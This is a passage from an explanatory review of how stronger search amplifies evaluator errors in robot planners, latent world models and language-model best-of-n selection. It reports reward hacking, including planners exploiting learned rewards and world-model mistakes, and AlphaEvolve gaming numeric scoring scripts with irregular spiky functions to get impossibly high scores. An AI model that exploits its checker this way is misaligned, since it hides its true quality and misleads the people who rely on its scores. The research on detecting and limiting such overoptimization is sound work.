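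Luo and colleagues could predict the problem before training by scoring the original policy's behaviour. An outcome becomes more common if it scores higher than the outcomes it can replace. In a block-stacking task, this rule identified one of three arrangements as vulnerable. Training then raised the share of wrong blocks in that arrangement from 20% to 69%, but did not raise it in the other two.

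### How much a planner can gain for certain

Bakshi and Bose derived a limit on how badly a planner can misjudge the benefit of its own choice. The gain is the difference between the weighted average return of the plans and their plain average. The limit is

|predicted gain − true gain| ≤ σ · s,

where σ is the standard deviation of the scorer's errors across the proposals and s is how far the planner has moved from weighting them equally. To calculate s, multiply each plan's weight by the number of plans, subtract 1, square the results, average them and take the square root. The difference between the two gains is the average of these unsquared departures, each multiplied by the plan's error, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits such an average to the product of the two spreads. An error that affects every proposal equally drops out.

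Suppose there are four plans and the errors have a standard deviation of 1.3.

| Plan | Score | True return | Weight, hard search | Weight, gentler search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 3.75 | 100% | 50% |
| B | 4 | 4.75 | 0 | 25% |
| C | 4 | 4.75 | 0 | 25% |
| D | 2 | 2.75 | 0 | 0 |

The scores and the true returns both average 4. Hard search has a predicted gain of 2, but it moves a distance of 1.73, so the prediction could be wrong by up to 1.3 × 1.73 = 2.25. The true gain could be as low as −0.25, which is its actual value in this example. Gentler search has a predicted gain of only 1, but it moves just 0.71, so the prediction can be wrong by at most 0.92. Its true gain is therefore at least 0.08, and in this example it is 0.25.

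The planner gets the best guarantee from a slightly different weighting, which ignores plans below a cut-off score and weights the others by how far they exceed it, divided by the temperature. It should lower the temperature until the temperature times the distance equals σ. In the example, this happens at a temperature of about 1.75, with weights of 52%, 24%, 24% and 0. If the errors vary as much as the scores, which have a standard deviation of 1.41 here, no weighting can guarantee a gain and the planner shouldn't search.

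Taking more samples makes the worst case of hard search worse. A planner that puts all its weight on the best of 16 plans moves a distance of 3.9, and with 256 plans it moves 16. If the scores are normally distributed, the top score rises only from 1.8 to 2.8 standard deviations above the average. The worst-case error therefore grows about fourfold, while the predicted gain grows by 60%. Real errors are rarely arranged in the worst possible way, so this comparison explains why hard search is risky but doesn't show that it usually fails.

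Bakshi and Bose tested the rule at 2,042 states, giving it the true spread of the errors, and it never lost. Standard hard search gained more on average in ten of thirteen settings, but lost between 1.6 and 8.0 standard deviations in its worst states. A planner that chooses again at every step has many chances to reach such a state.

The guarantee covers each choice only over the next 20 steps. On the drawer task, the planner's choices did harm within those steps. Summed over a run, they lost 151 points with 500 simulated labels and 373 with human labels, compared with a gain of 632 with the true reward. On the plate task, the choices still gained a little by this measure, and the loss came from where they left the robot after the 20 steps.

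### Measuring the error before searching

In practice, nobody knows σ. One common way to estimate it is to train several scorers and measure how much they disagree. This estimate was too low by a factor of up to 2.8, because scorers trained on the same labels share many of their mistakes.

Bakshi and Bose took 100 pairs of plans proposed by the planner, ranked the two plans in each pair, and counted how often the scorer agreed. If the scorer agrees on a fraction c of the pairs, the estimated correlation between its scores and the true returns is sin(π(c − ½)). At 75% agreement, the correlation is 0.71 and the spread of the errors is 71% of the spread of the scores. At 60% agreement, the correlation drops to 0.31 and the errors' spread rises to 95% of the scores', so the planner barely searches. At 50% or below, the planner gives every plan equal weight.

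The next table compares this calibrated rule with other fixes. The "cautious ensemble" averages the scores from five scorers and subtracts their standard deviation. The automatic temperature adapts to the scores but uses no calibration pairs.

| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Drawer, simulated labels | Drawer, human labels | Plate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied policy alone | 412 | 502 | 898 | 898 | 1,111 |
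| Equal weights, no search | 233 | 418 | 852 | 852 | 1,051 |
| Standard hard search | 262 | 356 | 504 | 216 | 436 |
| Cautious ensemble | 295 | 374 | 801 | 261 | 406 |
| Automatic temperature | 521 | 569 | 650 | 262 | 662 |
| Calibrated rule | 357 | 539 | 840 | 852 | 959 |

The cautious ensemble did well only on the drawer with simulated labels. There, the scorer's estimate of the whole run rose as the true return fell, which suggests that the planner was reaching states the scorer overrated. The five scorers disagreed about those states, so subtracting their disagreement steered the planner away from them. On the plate task and with human labels, the estimate fell along with the true return. Bakshi and Bose attribute this to the optimizer's curse. The scorers agreed about the plans they overrated, so there was no disagreement to subtract.

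The calibrated rule completed the task in all 50 runs in each of the three arm settings. It was safe largely because it limited search, and with human labels it did not search at all. On the arm it never did as well as the copied policy alone, and on the window task it missed some of the available gain.

The rule's safety depends on who ranks the 100 pairs. In the main test, Bakshi and Bose used the true returns, which a working robot wouldn't have. When the author whose labels had trained the drawer scorer also ranked the calibration pairs, the rule relied too heavily on the scorer, and the arm opened the drawer in only 5 of 10 runs. With the other author's rankings, it succeeded in all 10. Correcting for the many ties in the first author's rankings also raised the result to 10 of 10.

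Labeling recordings of the planner's own runs helped more than any change to the search. Bakshi and Bose trained a drawer scorer on 250 labeled pairs, ran the planner with it, and used the other 250 labels on recordings of those runs. Hard search then returned 834 instead of 504, with the same total number of labels. Adding the cautious ensemble raised this to 975, above the copied policy's 898. The method resembles Wu's repairs to KataGo, which attackers later got around. Bakshi and Bose ran only one round, and 2 of the 10 runs without the ensemble still failed.

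*CLOVER* (Ang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) builds this kind of correction into a driving planner. A network proposes 64 paths for the car, and a learned scorer predicts how a hand-written driving metric would rate them. The metric needs the future positions of other vehicles, so the car can't compute it on the road. During training, Ang and colleagues repeatedly refit the scorer to the metric's ratings of the planner's current proposals, because they expect that simply maximizing an imperfect scorer would exploit its errors.

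A stronger optimizer got worse results with the learned reward. Bakshi and Bose tried a version of the cross-entropy method that rewarded disagreement among the scorers instead of penalizing it. With the true reward it was the best planner they tested, but with the learned reward it never completed the plate task and its return was only 68. Its performance still collapsed when they removed the bonus for disagreement and when they gave it the same search budget as the standard planner.

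### Choosing among a robot's own suggestions

Many newer robots run on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Developers can apply best-of-n selection to these models by sampling n candidate actions and choosing the one a learned verifier scores highest. If the robot performs worse as n grows, the search is amplifying the verifier's errors, in the strict sense of the term.

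Bakshi and Bose found that choosing among more candidate actions could lower the return on both arm tasks they tested. They generated candidates by adding noise to the copied policy's action. A single noisy action gave a return of 755 on the drawer task and 878 on the plate task. With a verifier trained on 500 pairs, choosing among 16 or more candidates reduced these returns to 530 and 375. With 2,000 pairs, selection beat a single noisy action at every number of candidates tested.

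In *RoboMonkey*, Kwok, Agia and colleagues (2025) report both outcomes with larger models. Their system draws a few actions from the robot's model, fits a normal distribution to them, samples more candidates from that distribution and uses a verifier to choose one. They compared their verifier with V-GPS, an earlier learned value function, by measuring how far the chosen action was from a human demonstrator's. V-GPS chose worse actions once it had more than eight candidates. RoboMonkey's verifier, trained on 20 million comparisons, was still choosing better actions as the number of candidates reached 64. The test somewhat favours RoboMonkey's verifier, because its training comparisons also ranked actions by their distance from the demonstrator's.

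On a real arm, RoboMonkey completed 60% of unfamiliar tasks, compared with 35% for the robot's model alone and 30% with V-GPS. V-GPS didn't help, but with only 40 trials behind each figure, the five-point drop is too small to count as measurable harm.

Selection can also keep helping with far less training data if the verifier learns from the right cases. In *DIVER*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a very small verifier on the successes and failures of the same policy that later proposed the candidates. They gave extra weight to moments when the policy's suggestions differed most, such as just before a grasp. On a set of long simulated tasks, one policy succeeded 83.5% of the time alone, 84.0% with four candidates, 87.5% with 16 and 89.3% with 32. On a real arm, 16 candidates raised success from 58.3% to 71.9%.

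Park and colleagues also tried Robometer as the verifier. Using it to choose among 16 candidates raised success on another set of simulated tasks from 43.1% to 50.1%, even though Luo and colleagues had found that training against the same model taught a robot to open the wrong drawer. The tasks differed, but the amount of optimization probably matters too. Training can make a rare mistake common, but choosing among 16 candidates leaves the policy fixed, so the robot can't move far from its usual behaviour.

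### A perfect formula is not a typical one

The true reward in Bakshi and Bose's experiment is itself a hand-written formula, which rewards HalfCheetah for moving forward and subtracts a small penalty for effort. The experiment treats this formula as correct by definition. If the robot earned a high return by sliding along on its back, that would count as good running. The contrast between 262 and 980 is therefore between a learned reward and a perfect one, and it doesn't show how a flawed formula would have done.

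The limit on misjudged gains also applies to flawed formulas, because it depends only on the size of the errors across the proposals. A direct test would give the same planner a plausible but incomplete formula, such as a reward for keeping the hand close to the drawer handle. Under hard search, the arm might stay beside the handle and never pull. Running the planner at several temperatures with this formula, and then with a learned reward that has a similar correlation on the proposals, would show which gets worse faster, but no study described here does this.

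On a real robot, even a correct scoring formula may receive wrong inputs. A simulator provides the exact distance a drawer is open, but a real robot has to estimate it from its sensors, often with a learned model. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveys about 150 ways of scoring robot behaviour and concludes that written rules can give strong guarantees, but only if the rules, the robot's estimate of its surroundings and the assumed physics all match the task.

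Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, come closest to the missing comparison, although they trained policies instead of planning. They began with hand-written rewards already known to fail. One rewarded automated cars for the average speed of traffic, so the cars learned to block a motorway's on-ramp and keep others from merging. Another weighted the cost of insulin treatment so heavily that the policy sacrificed the patient's health.

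The experiments compared rewards learned from scratch with repaired ones, which keep the original formula and add a learned correction. With the same number of preference labels, the repaired rewards matched or beat the alternatives in all four test environments. Rewards learned from scratch could sometimes catch up with enough labels, but in three environments their results swung widely or got worse as labels were added. The flawed formulas apparently still contained information that would have taken many labels to relearn.

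When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues optimized the repaired rewards for longer, performance held steady or improved in the traffic and pandemic environments but eventually deteriorated in the insulin one. They don't report the same test for the original formulas or the rewards learned from scratch, so we don't know how those would have compared. Because they chose formulas that failed badly and generated all the preference labels from the true reward, we can't tell from the study how often either kind of reward fails in practice.

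*FLoRA* (Xiong, Eappen and Jagannathan, 2025) compared hand-written and learned scorers within a driving planner. Several programs proposed paths for a car, and the scorer was a set of expert-written rules, a neural network, or a set of logical rules learned from human driving. For the learned rules, people supplied the basic conditions, such as a safe time to collision, and training set the thresholds and the logical connections between them. The planner drove better in simulation with the learned rules than with either alternative. Expert rules can therefore be the weaker choice on average, but the comparison doesn't isolate how each scorer's errors change as the planner searches harder.

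Restricting the form of a cost function may protect a planner even when data determine the weights. In *Learning the MPC objective function from human preferences*, Krupa, El Hasnaouy and colleagues (2025) fitted a planning cost for three masses joined by springs. They fixed its form in advance as a quadratic function of positions, speeds and forces, so by the usual definition it is a hand-written evaluation with tuned weights. The planner then minimized this cost as fully as it could. With 1,000 comparisons, the true cost was on average 1.3% higher than when planning with the correct formula, and with 20 comparisons it was 36% higher.

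Accuracy was again an unreliable guide. The cost fitted to 100 comparisons ranked 95.0% of test pairs correctly and the one fitted to 60 ranked 94.8%, yet the first led to a true cost 11% higher. There was no collapse like the drawer's, though. The simulated judge used a quadratic formula, as the fitted cost did, so only the weights could be wrong. If an operator cared mainly about keeping the masses from hitting a wall, no choice of weights would express that preference, and extra comparisons wouldn't fix the problem.

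## What if the evaluation is hand-written but the world model is learned?

Bakshi and Bose gave their planner an exact simulator and a learned reward. Many robot planners instead combine a hand-written cost function, often just the distance to a goal, with a learned world model that predicts where each plan leads. The hand-written cost function gives little protection against the model's errors, because it scores the predicted outcome even when the prediction is wrong. *RENEW* (2026) calls this problem model exploitation, in which an optimizer finds transitions that the model gets wrong and achieves high predicted returns that don't carry over to the real environment.

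### Planning in a latent space

A latent world model predicts compact summaries of images instead of the images themselves. An encoder network turns each camera image into a list of numbers, called a latent state. A predictor network takes a latent state and an action and returns the next latent state. The user supplies the goal as an image, which the encoder also converts to a latent state. The evaluation of a plan is usually the squared distance between its last predicted state and the goal state, where lower is better. If a plan ends at (3, 1) and the goal is at (1, 2), the squared distance is 4 + 1 = 5, though real latent states contain hundreds of numbers. People write this formula, but training determines the coordinates that go into it, so the evaluation is only partly hand-written.

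According to *Beyond the Next Step* (2026), researchers usually evaluate recent models of this kind by planning in latent space and replanning as the agent moves. The most common planner is again the cross-entropy method, which samples action sequences and refits its distribution to the best of them, usually for 30 rounds. Repeated refitting can amplify a small error. Suppose the model makes very strong pushes score slightly better than they should. A few extra strong pushes survive the first round, the second round samples more of them, and after many rounds the planner may sample little else.

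### When thirty rounds do worse than eleven

Tian and colleagues measured this effect on Wall, a task where an agent must pass through a door between two rooms. They ran the planner once on each of 148 problems, using the published world model DINO-WM, and executed its current plan after every round. The success rate peaked at 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60. The predicted cost kept falling over the first 30 rounds while the true cost rose after round 11, so further search amplified the model's errors.

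The planner increasingly chose plans because of the model's mistakes. At round 10, an average of 85% of the difference in predicted cost between two candidate plans carried over to their true costs. By round 20, 44% did.

Tian and colleagues ran the same test on thirteen combinations of world model, task and planner. The planners included MPPI, the weighted-averaging method that Bakshi and Bose used. The table shows the share of problems that the planner solved in some round but not with its final plan.

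| World model | Task | Cross-entropy method | MPPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM | Wall | 52% | 68% |
| JEPA-WM | Wall | 14% | 32% |
| LeWM | Reacher (two-jointed arm) | 47% | – |
| LeWM | Cube (arm moves a cube) | 16% | 17% |
| LeWM | PushT (pushing a block) | 8% | – |
| LeWM | TwoRoom (navigation) | 7% | 7% |
| JEPA-WM | PushT | 6% | – |
| DINO-WM | PushT | 0% | – |
| DINO-WM | PointMaze (navigation) | 0% | – |

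These figures count losses but not gains. On Cube, the cross-entropy method lost 16% of the problems it had solved, but its success rate fell only from 68% in its best round to 64%, because later rounds solved other problems.

The extreme result on Wall comes from incorrect labels in the training data. In the training images, the agent moves two units per unit of action, but the position labels record only one. The model therefore underestimates how far large actions carry the agent, and the planner exploits this error. Fine-tuning the model on corrected labels raised the final success rate from 39% to 82% and cut the share of lost problems from 52% to 5%. The developers' settings for Wall also avoid most of the damage, because they stop each search after 10 rounds and let the agent plan again. With a second plan, the agent solved 88% of the problems.

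### Why the bad plans look normal

Tian and colleagues found no score that reliably detected suspicious plans, although detecting them is the obvious remedy. They compared plans that still worked with plans that had stopped working, and measured how often each score ranked a bad plan as more suspicious than a good one. Random guessing would do so 50% of the time. The predicted cost did so 51% of the time on Wall and 55% on Cube, and the distance from the predicted end state to the training data did so 47% and 46% of the time.

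These scores fail because they rely on the prediction that the planner has already optimized. A bad plan's predicted future ends at a realistic state close to the goal, just as a good plan's does. Restricting actions to the range in the training data isn't enough either. It raised success on Wall to 52% but slightly lowered it on Cube, where the bad plans mostly combined ordinary actions into a sequence the model mispredicted.

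The round-trip check measures the mismatch between a plan's actions and its predicted states. Tian and colleagues trained a small network to infer the actions that connect two consecutive states. For example, a plan's movements might add up to 10 units, while the network infers only 5 from the predicted states. The planner adds the average squared mismatch, times a weight, to the predicted cost. Suppose a bad plan has a predicted cost of 2 and an average squared mismatch of 6, and a good plan has a cost of 3 and a mismatch of 1. With a weight of 0.5, their totals are 5 and 3.5, so the planner now chooses the good plan.

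The network recovers only the sum of the actions, because these world models predict one state for every five actions. Moving right and then left can end in the same place as moving left and then right, so the states don't reveal the order. On TwoRoom, a network trained to recover each action did no better than guessing the average.

The check raised the final plan's success rate from 39% to 76% on Wall and from 64% to 79% on Cube without retraining the world model, and it added at most 3.1% to planning time. It weakens the amplification on Wall but doesn't remove it, since doubling the search to 60 rounds still lowered success from 76% to 65%. The check can also hurt planners that didn't need it. It lowered success from 100% to 92% on PointMaze and from 67% to 52% with JEPA-WM on PushT, though both tests used fewer than 100 problems.

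### Choosing a plan and improving one

A world model can be good enough to choose between plans even when it is a poor guide to improving them. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026) showed this in *CriticJEPA* with a gradient-descent planner. At each step, the planner calculates how a small change to each action would affect the predicted cost, then adjusts the actions to lower that cost. The task was AntMaze, in which a simulated four-legged robot walks through a maze.

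Over the first 10 steps, the actual distance between the state the robot reached and its target fell from 25.3 to 23.0. It was 22.8 after 30 steps and 23.4 after 90. The predicted distance kept falling, and the optimism gap nearly doubled, from 8.6 to 16.7. Unlike on Wall, the extra search did not make the plan much worse.

Liu and colleagues then gave the same model eight plans at a time from three sources and executed all of them from identical starting states.

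| Source of the plans | Correlation of predicted and true distance | Model picks the best of eight | True distance of its pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long gradient search | −0.03 | 12% | 24.3 |
| Recorded actions | 0.41 | 27% | 30.1 |
| Network that proposes plans for the goal | 0.28 | 22% | 23.0 |

A random choice would pick the best plan 12.5% of the time, so the model's scores were no help in choosing among the plans from gradient search. One reason is that gradient search moves towards actions for which the model increasingly underestimates the distance. Such errors can change the ranking of the plans, unlike an error shared by all of them. The plans from long searches may also have been closer in true quality, which would make them harder to rank.

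CriticJEPA, the planner built on this result, uses one network to propose plans and the world model to choose among them. It succeeded in 78.7% of AntMaze runs, while long gradient search succeeded in 67.6% and used about 80 times as much computation. Adding five gradient steps, with a penalty for moving away from the original proposal, raised CriticJEPA's success rate to 89.1%. In a separate test on one of the models, success peaked at 94.7% with two steps and fell to 90.7% with twenty.

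### How prediction errors grow with the horizon

Each predicted state becomes the input to the next prediction, so errors can accumulate. Song and Cai (2026), in *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models*, derived a limit on this growth for models of linked objects, such as networks of software tools. If the links are fixed and the starting state is exact, the error after k steps is at most

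ε · (L<sup>k</sup> − 1) / (L − 1),

where ε is the largest new error in one step and L is the most by which a step can multiply an existing error. With ε = 0.01 and L = 1.2, the limit is 0.07 after five steps and 1.87 after twenty. With L = 0.8, it never exceeds 0.05, because each step shrinks the old errors.

Measured errors often grow far more slowly than this worst case. When Song and Cai extended predictions from 8 to 48 steps, the median error rose by between 10% and 62% for five of their six models. The sixth was inaccurate from the first step. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (Singh, 2026) compares a model's predictions in a navigation task with the assumption that nothing moves. The model's error was 9% of that baseline's at 25 steps and 19% at 75.

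Looking further ahead can therefore help despite the extra error. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026) tested a planner on sixteen simulated robot-arm tasks, giving it an image of the completed task as its goal. Predicting 30 steps ahead instead of five raised success from 30% to 47% with the same total computation. The longer horizon gave the planner new information about whether a plan reached the goal, while the extra rounds of search at a fixed horizon on Wall only fitted the plan more closely to the same flawed predictions.

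### When the distance formula is at fault

Accurate predictions don't guarantee that distance in latent space is useful. Sommer and Schilling proved in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) that which of two goals is closer can differ between two equally accurate models. For example, suppose the agent is at (0, 0), goal A at (1, 0) and goal B at (0, 2), so A is closer. Multiplying the first coordinate by 10 everywhere, and adjusting the predictor to match, leaves every prediction as accurate as before, but A is now 10 units away and B is still 2.

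Singh found a practical case in TwoRoom, using a reproduction of LeWM. Latent distance stopped rising once the agent was about 80 units from the goal and began to fall beyond about 120, so a planner could lower its cost by moving away from the goal. With goals 100 steps away, the agent failed 37 of 50 times, and in 26 of those failures it finished further from the goal than it started. Singh then replaced the cost and left the world model unchanged.

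| Cost | Reproduced model | Original model |
|---|---|---|
| Squared latent distance | 26% | 14% |
| Distance between positions decoded from the latent states | 88% | 70% |
| Learned estimate of the number of steps to the goal | 98% | 34% |

The learned estimate did best with the reproduced model, partly because it gave worse scores to goals on the other side of the wall. It did much worse with the original model, whose predictions were less accurate. The average error of the estimate's first version was 74% larger on predicted states than on real ones. Training it on predicted states as well cut that difference to 11%, but the planner still reached only 34% of the goals. Performance dropped less with the decoded position, which comes from a simple linear formula. This supports the idea that simpler evaluations are safer in states unlike the training data, though Singh tested only one environment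 and one training run per model.

Sommer and Schilling compared latent distance with a learned critic, a network that estimates how many steps remain until the goal. The next table shows success rates for the cross-entropy method with two world models.

| Task | LeWM, distance | LeWM, critic | PLDM, distance | PLDM, critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom, goal 100 steps away | 13.3% | 73.0% | 52.0% | 49.3% |
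| Cube, goal 100 steps away | 58.0% | 77.7% | 58.7% | 69.3% |
| Reacher, strict accuracy | 80.3% | 63.3% | 80.0% | 56.3% |

The critic corrected serious failures on TwoRoom with LeWM, where the planner had done badly despite testing 9,000 plans per decision. Sommer and Schilling conclude that a learned critic can fix failures that more search can't. This is plausible, but they didn't test it directly, because they ran each standard planner at only one search budget.

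On Reacher, the critic made the cross-entropy method worse but slightly helped a gradient planner that tested a third as many plans. The cross-entropy method may have exploited the critic's errors because it tested more plans, or the critic may have been imprecise close to the goal.

A better cost function also can't correct a false prediction. In some Cube runs, LeWM predicted that the cube would attach to the arm after a missed grasp. Sommer and Schilling fine-tuned the world models on recordings of their own planner's runs and then retrained the planner. The planner's success rate with goals 25 steps away rose from 92.7% to 95.0% with LeWM and from 85.3% to 93.3% with PLDM.

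### Does a stronger optimizer exploit the model more?

In *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning*, Younger (2026) found no sign of this in a simulated robot that had to reach goals while avoiding hazards. Younger's hybrid planner samples a plan, then improves it by solving a series of simpler problems that approximate the original near the current plan. The planners it was compared with only sampled plans, but drew 128 times as many in about the same time.

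All the planners overestimated their returns by similar amounts, between 2.05 and 2.19 with a 10-step horizon and between 2.41 and 2.56 with a 30-step horizon. At every horizon, the hybrid's overestimate was within the sampling planners' range or very close to it. Younger attributes the general overestimation to the value network, which was trained to predict the results of better-than-average actions.

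The result is good evidence that gradients don't always make exploitation worse. The hybrid's sampled starting plan and limited steps may have helped, as short refinement did in CriticJEPA. But the result is weak evidence about hand-written costs, because the reward, the value and the safety constraint were all learned.

### Finding the faulty part

Replacing one part of a planner and keeping the rest can show where an error enters. *pico-WAM* (Pandya, 2026) did this for a task in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block onto a target. The hand-written cost measured the distance between the corners of the block and those of the target, plus a small penalty if the agent was far from the block. Applying the same formula to the simulator's states instead of the model's predictions increased the block's overlap with the target by 12.2 percentage points. With the learned model, the chosen plans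 were predicted to make 10.9 pixels of progress on average but made only 1.2. Much of the error was therefore in the predicted states.

Alrasheed and colleagues made a similar replacement and got the opposite result. They gave the planner the real simulator and the true distances of the hand and objects from their targets, but let it look only five steps ahead. It succeeded 92% of the time when the target was five steps away. At twenty steps it succeeded 41% of the time, almost the same as the learned model's 40%, so better predictions would hardly have helped there. The problem was combining a distance cost with a short search, because a useful action, such as moving around an object before grasping it, may first increase the distance.

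By the same reasoning, the failures on Wall came mainly from errors in the predicted states, because correcting the training labels removed most of the failures. Longer search made these prediction errors more harmful. In Singh's experiment, the fault was in the cost function. On AntMaze, it was largely in the search, because the same model and cost function worked much better with different candidate plans and fewer gradient steps.

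Search can therefore amplify errors even with a hand-written cost if the cost's inputs are learned, and switching to a learned cost sometimes helps. Neither Singh nor Sommer and Schilling compared the two kinds of cost over a range of search budgets, so it remains unclear which gets worse faster as a planner searches more with the same world model.

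## Do programmed checkers hold up better than learned ones in language-model search?

Language models should allow a cleaner comparison than robots do. A system can generate one set of answers and choose among them twice, changing only the checker. A learned checker is usually a reward model fitted to human preferences or a verifier trained to judge the steps of a solution. A programmed checker is hand-written code, such as a test suite, a script that computes a score, or a proof checker.

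Programmed and learned checkers tend to make different errors. A learned checker may measure what people want, such as a clear explanation, but only approximately. A programmed checker can exactly measure something slightly different from what people want, such as whether a program passes twelve particular tests.

### Quality rises, then falls

Measuring how selection affects true quality takes a huge number of human judgements. To avoid collecting them, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, most of which were used to train "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues then used a proxy to pick the best of up to 60,000 answers and looked up the gold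 score of the answer it picked.

They measured how far selection had moved the output from the original model's usual answers with the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For best-of-n it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, using natural logarithms. If d is the square root of this number, the average gain in gold score over a random answer closely followed the formula

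R = d(α − βd),

where α sets the initial benefit of selection and β how quickly the proxy's errors eat into it. Quality peaks at d = α/(2β). Beyond d = α/β, the chosen answers are worse than random ones. The table works this out for α = 1 and β = 0.25, values picked only for illustration.

| Answers sampled | Distance d | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
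| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The decline is slow because the distance grows slowly with n. Gao and colleagues settled on the formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more labels gave better answers and a weaker decline, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Training a language model against the proxy, instead of selecting among its answers, also made quality rise and then fall.

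As shown earlier, normally distributed noise can't cause such a fall. Gao and colleagues blame the fall mainly on answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. Suppose longer answers were always better in that data, so the proxy learned to prefer length. Strong selection then picks answers so long that the extra length no longer helps.

The gold model is itself a learned checker, so the experiment doesn't measure any difference between the gold model's scores and what people want. Gao and colleagues also warn that reward models may resemble each other, so a proxy's scores could match the gold model's more closely than they would match people's judgments.

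### How many samples can the labels support?

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with newer models and varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and their proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion. They generated 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, then found the sample size at which each proxy's choices had the highest gold score.

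This peak gain grew roughly as √log M, where M is the number of comparisons. This growth is very slow, since increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises √log M by only 40%. The pattern also held when simulated noise flipped a third of the labels.

Aouad and colleagues proved a matching limit for a simplified case in which the true qualities of answers are independent and normally distributed. No method of selection can gain more than

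σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the spread of true quality, K the KL divergence, and p the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. When K is small, too little search limits the gain. When K is large, too few labels do, and more search can only exploit the proxy's errors. They therefore recommend letting K grow in step with log(pM). For best-of-n, K is about log n − 1, so ten times as many comparisons justify about ten times as many samples.

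The rule gives a rate of growth but not a safe starting number, because developers don't know p. Aouad and colleagues used the gold model's scores to locate each peak. A developer without a gold model would need fresh human judgements at several sample sizes to find the peak.

### When rare errors are enormous

A common safeguard is to limit the KL divergence from the original model. It works if the reward model's errors are normally distributed. For example, if the errors have a standard deviation of 1, a model with a KL divergence of 0.02 from the original can have an average error at most √(2 × 0.02) = 0.2 points higher.

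The safeguard fails if the errors have a heavy tail, meaning that the chance of an error falls only slowly as its size grows. Suppose the chance of an error above x points is 1/x², so that one answer in a trillion is overrated by more than a million points. A model that learned to give such answers 0.1% of the time would raise its average score by over 1,000 points, while the true quality of its answers would hardly change. Its KL divergence would be only about 0.02, because the other 99.9% of its answers would be unchanged.

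Best-of-n has the same problem, but it develops more gradually as the sample grows. With errors like these, which are unrelated to quality, the top score in a large enough sample depends almost entirely on its error, so the chosen answer is no better on average than a random one.

Inference-time pessimism addresses over-optimization when the system chooses an answer, without retraining the model. It limits how strongly the highest scores can affect the choice, because those scores may be wrong. Aouad and colleagues list such adjustments, including one that Huang and colleagues published in 2025, among the methods that can reduce the harm from over-optimization.

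A simple cautious rule is to pick at random from the top-scoring sixteenth of the samples. Suppose the reward model grossly overrates 0.1% of answers. The top-scoring answer out of 4,096 samples will be one of these 98% of the time. The cautious rule can make any type of answer at most 16 times as common, so overrated answers make up at most 1.6% of the output, however many samples the system draws. But the rule helps less when the scores are right. With perfect scores and normally distributed quality, it gains about 2 standard deviations, compared with 3.6 for picking the top answer.

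### Checking each step

A system can also search before an answer is complete. A step verifier is a learned model that scores partial solutions, for example after each line of a calculation. The system writes several versions of the next step, keeps those with the best scores, and continues from them.

Scoring each step instead of only complete answers gives the verifier's errors more chances to affect the result. Suppose a solution has ten steps and the search compares 16 versions of each. It generates about as much text as 16 complete answers, but it relies on 160 scores instead of 16. If the verifier grossly overrates 1% of what it scores, the chance of at least one such error rises from 15% to 80%.

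Scoring each step also helps by letting the search drop a bad line of reasoning early and use its compute elsewhere. A search that keeps several partial solutions can also recover from an overrated step, unless the verifier overrates the later steps too, as KataGo's network did with rings. Gao and colleagues tested only complete answers and left step-by-step search to later work.

### A loophole from start to finish

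Programmed checkers can fail as badly as learned ones. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) tested AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, on 67 mathematical problems. In AlphaEvolve, a language model rewrites programs, a script scores what they produce, and the better programs become the starting point for the next round. AlphaEvolve matched the best known solutions to most of the problems and improved on several, but it also exploited loopholes in some of the scoring scripts.

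One of these problems asks for a function f that still overlaps heavily with itself after a shift. The score is the smallest overlap for any shift t between 0 and 1, divided by the square of the function's total area:

min ∫ f(x) f(x + t) dx / (∫ f(x) dx)².

Georgiev and colleagues let AlphaEvolve propose any function, and their script scored each one by estimating the integrals numerically. Mathematicians had already proved that the best possible score lies between 0.37 and 0.411. Every time, AlphaEvolve eventually found a highly irregular function that exploited errors in the estimates and received an impossibly high score.

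A simplified example shows how a script that checks only a finite number of points can go wrong:

1. The script tests eleven shifts: 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.
2. The function consists of 20 spikes spaced 0.1 apart, each 0.01 wide and 100 high. Each has an area of 1, so the total area is 20 and its square is 400.
3. A shift of 1 lines up ten pairs of spikes. Each pair contributes 100 × 100 × 0.01 = 100, so the overlap is 1,000 and the score is 2.5. Smaller tested shifts line up more pairs, which makes 2.5 the lowest score the script finds.
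4. At a shift of 0.05, which the script never tests, no spikes overlap. The true score is 0.
5. Making the spikes half as wide and twice as high doubles the false score to 5, and there is no limit to how often this trick works.

A genuine improvement on the best known function could raise the score by at most 0.041, so a search that selects whatever scores highest will keep the spikes once it finds them.

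For related problems, Georgiev and colleagues allowed only step functions, which are flat over intervals of a fixed width. As a step function slides past itself, the overlap changes linearly between whole-step shifts. A script that tests every whole-step shift will therefore find the true minimum, and it would score the spikes at 0. With step functions, AlphaEvolve set new records on several related problems. In one, where the score can't exceed 1, it raised the best known result from 0.889 to 0.961. A strong search became useful on problems of this kind once the script was exact, but the search method had also improved by then, so the script doesn't account for all of the improvement.

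### Exact about the wrong thing

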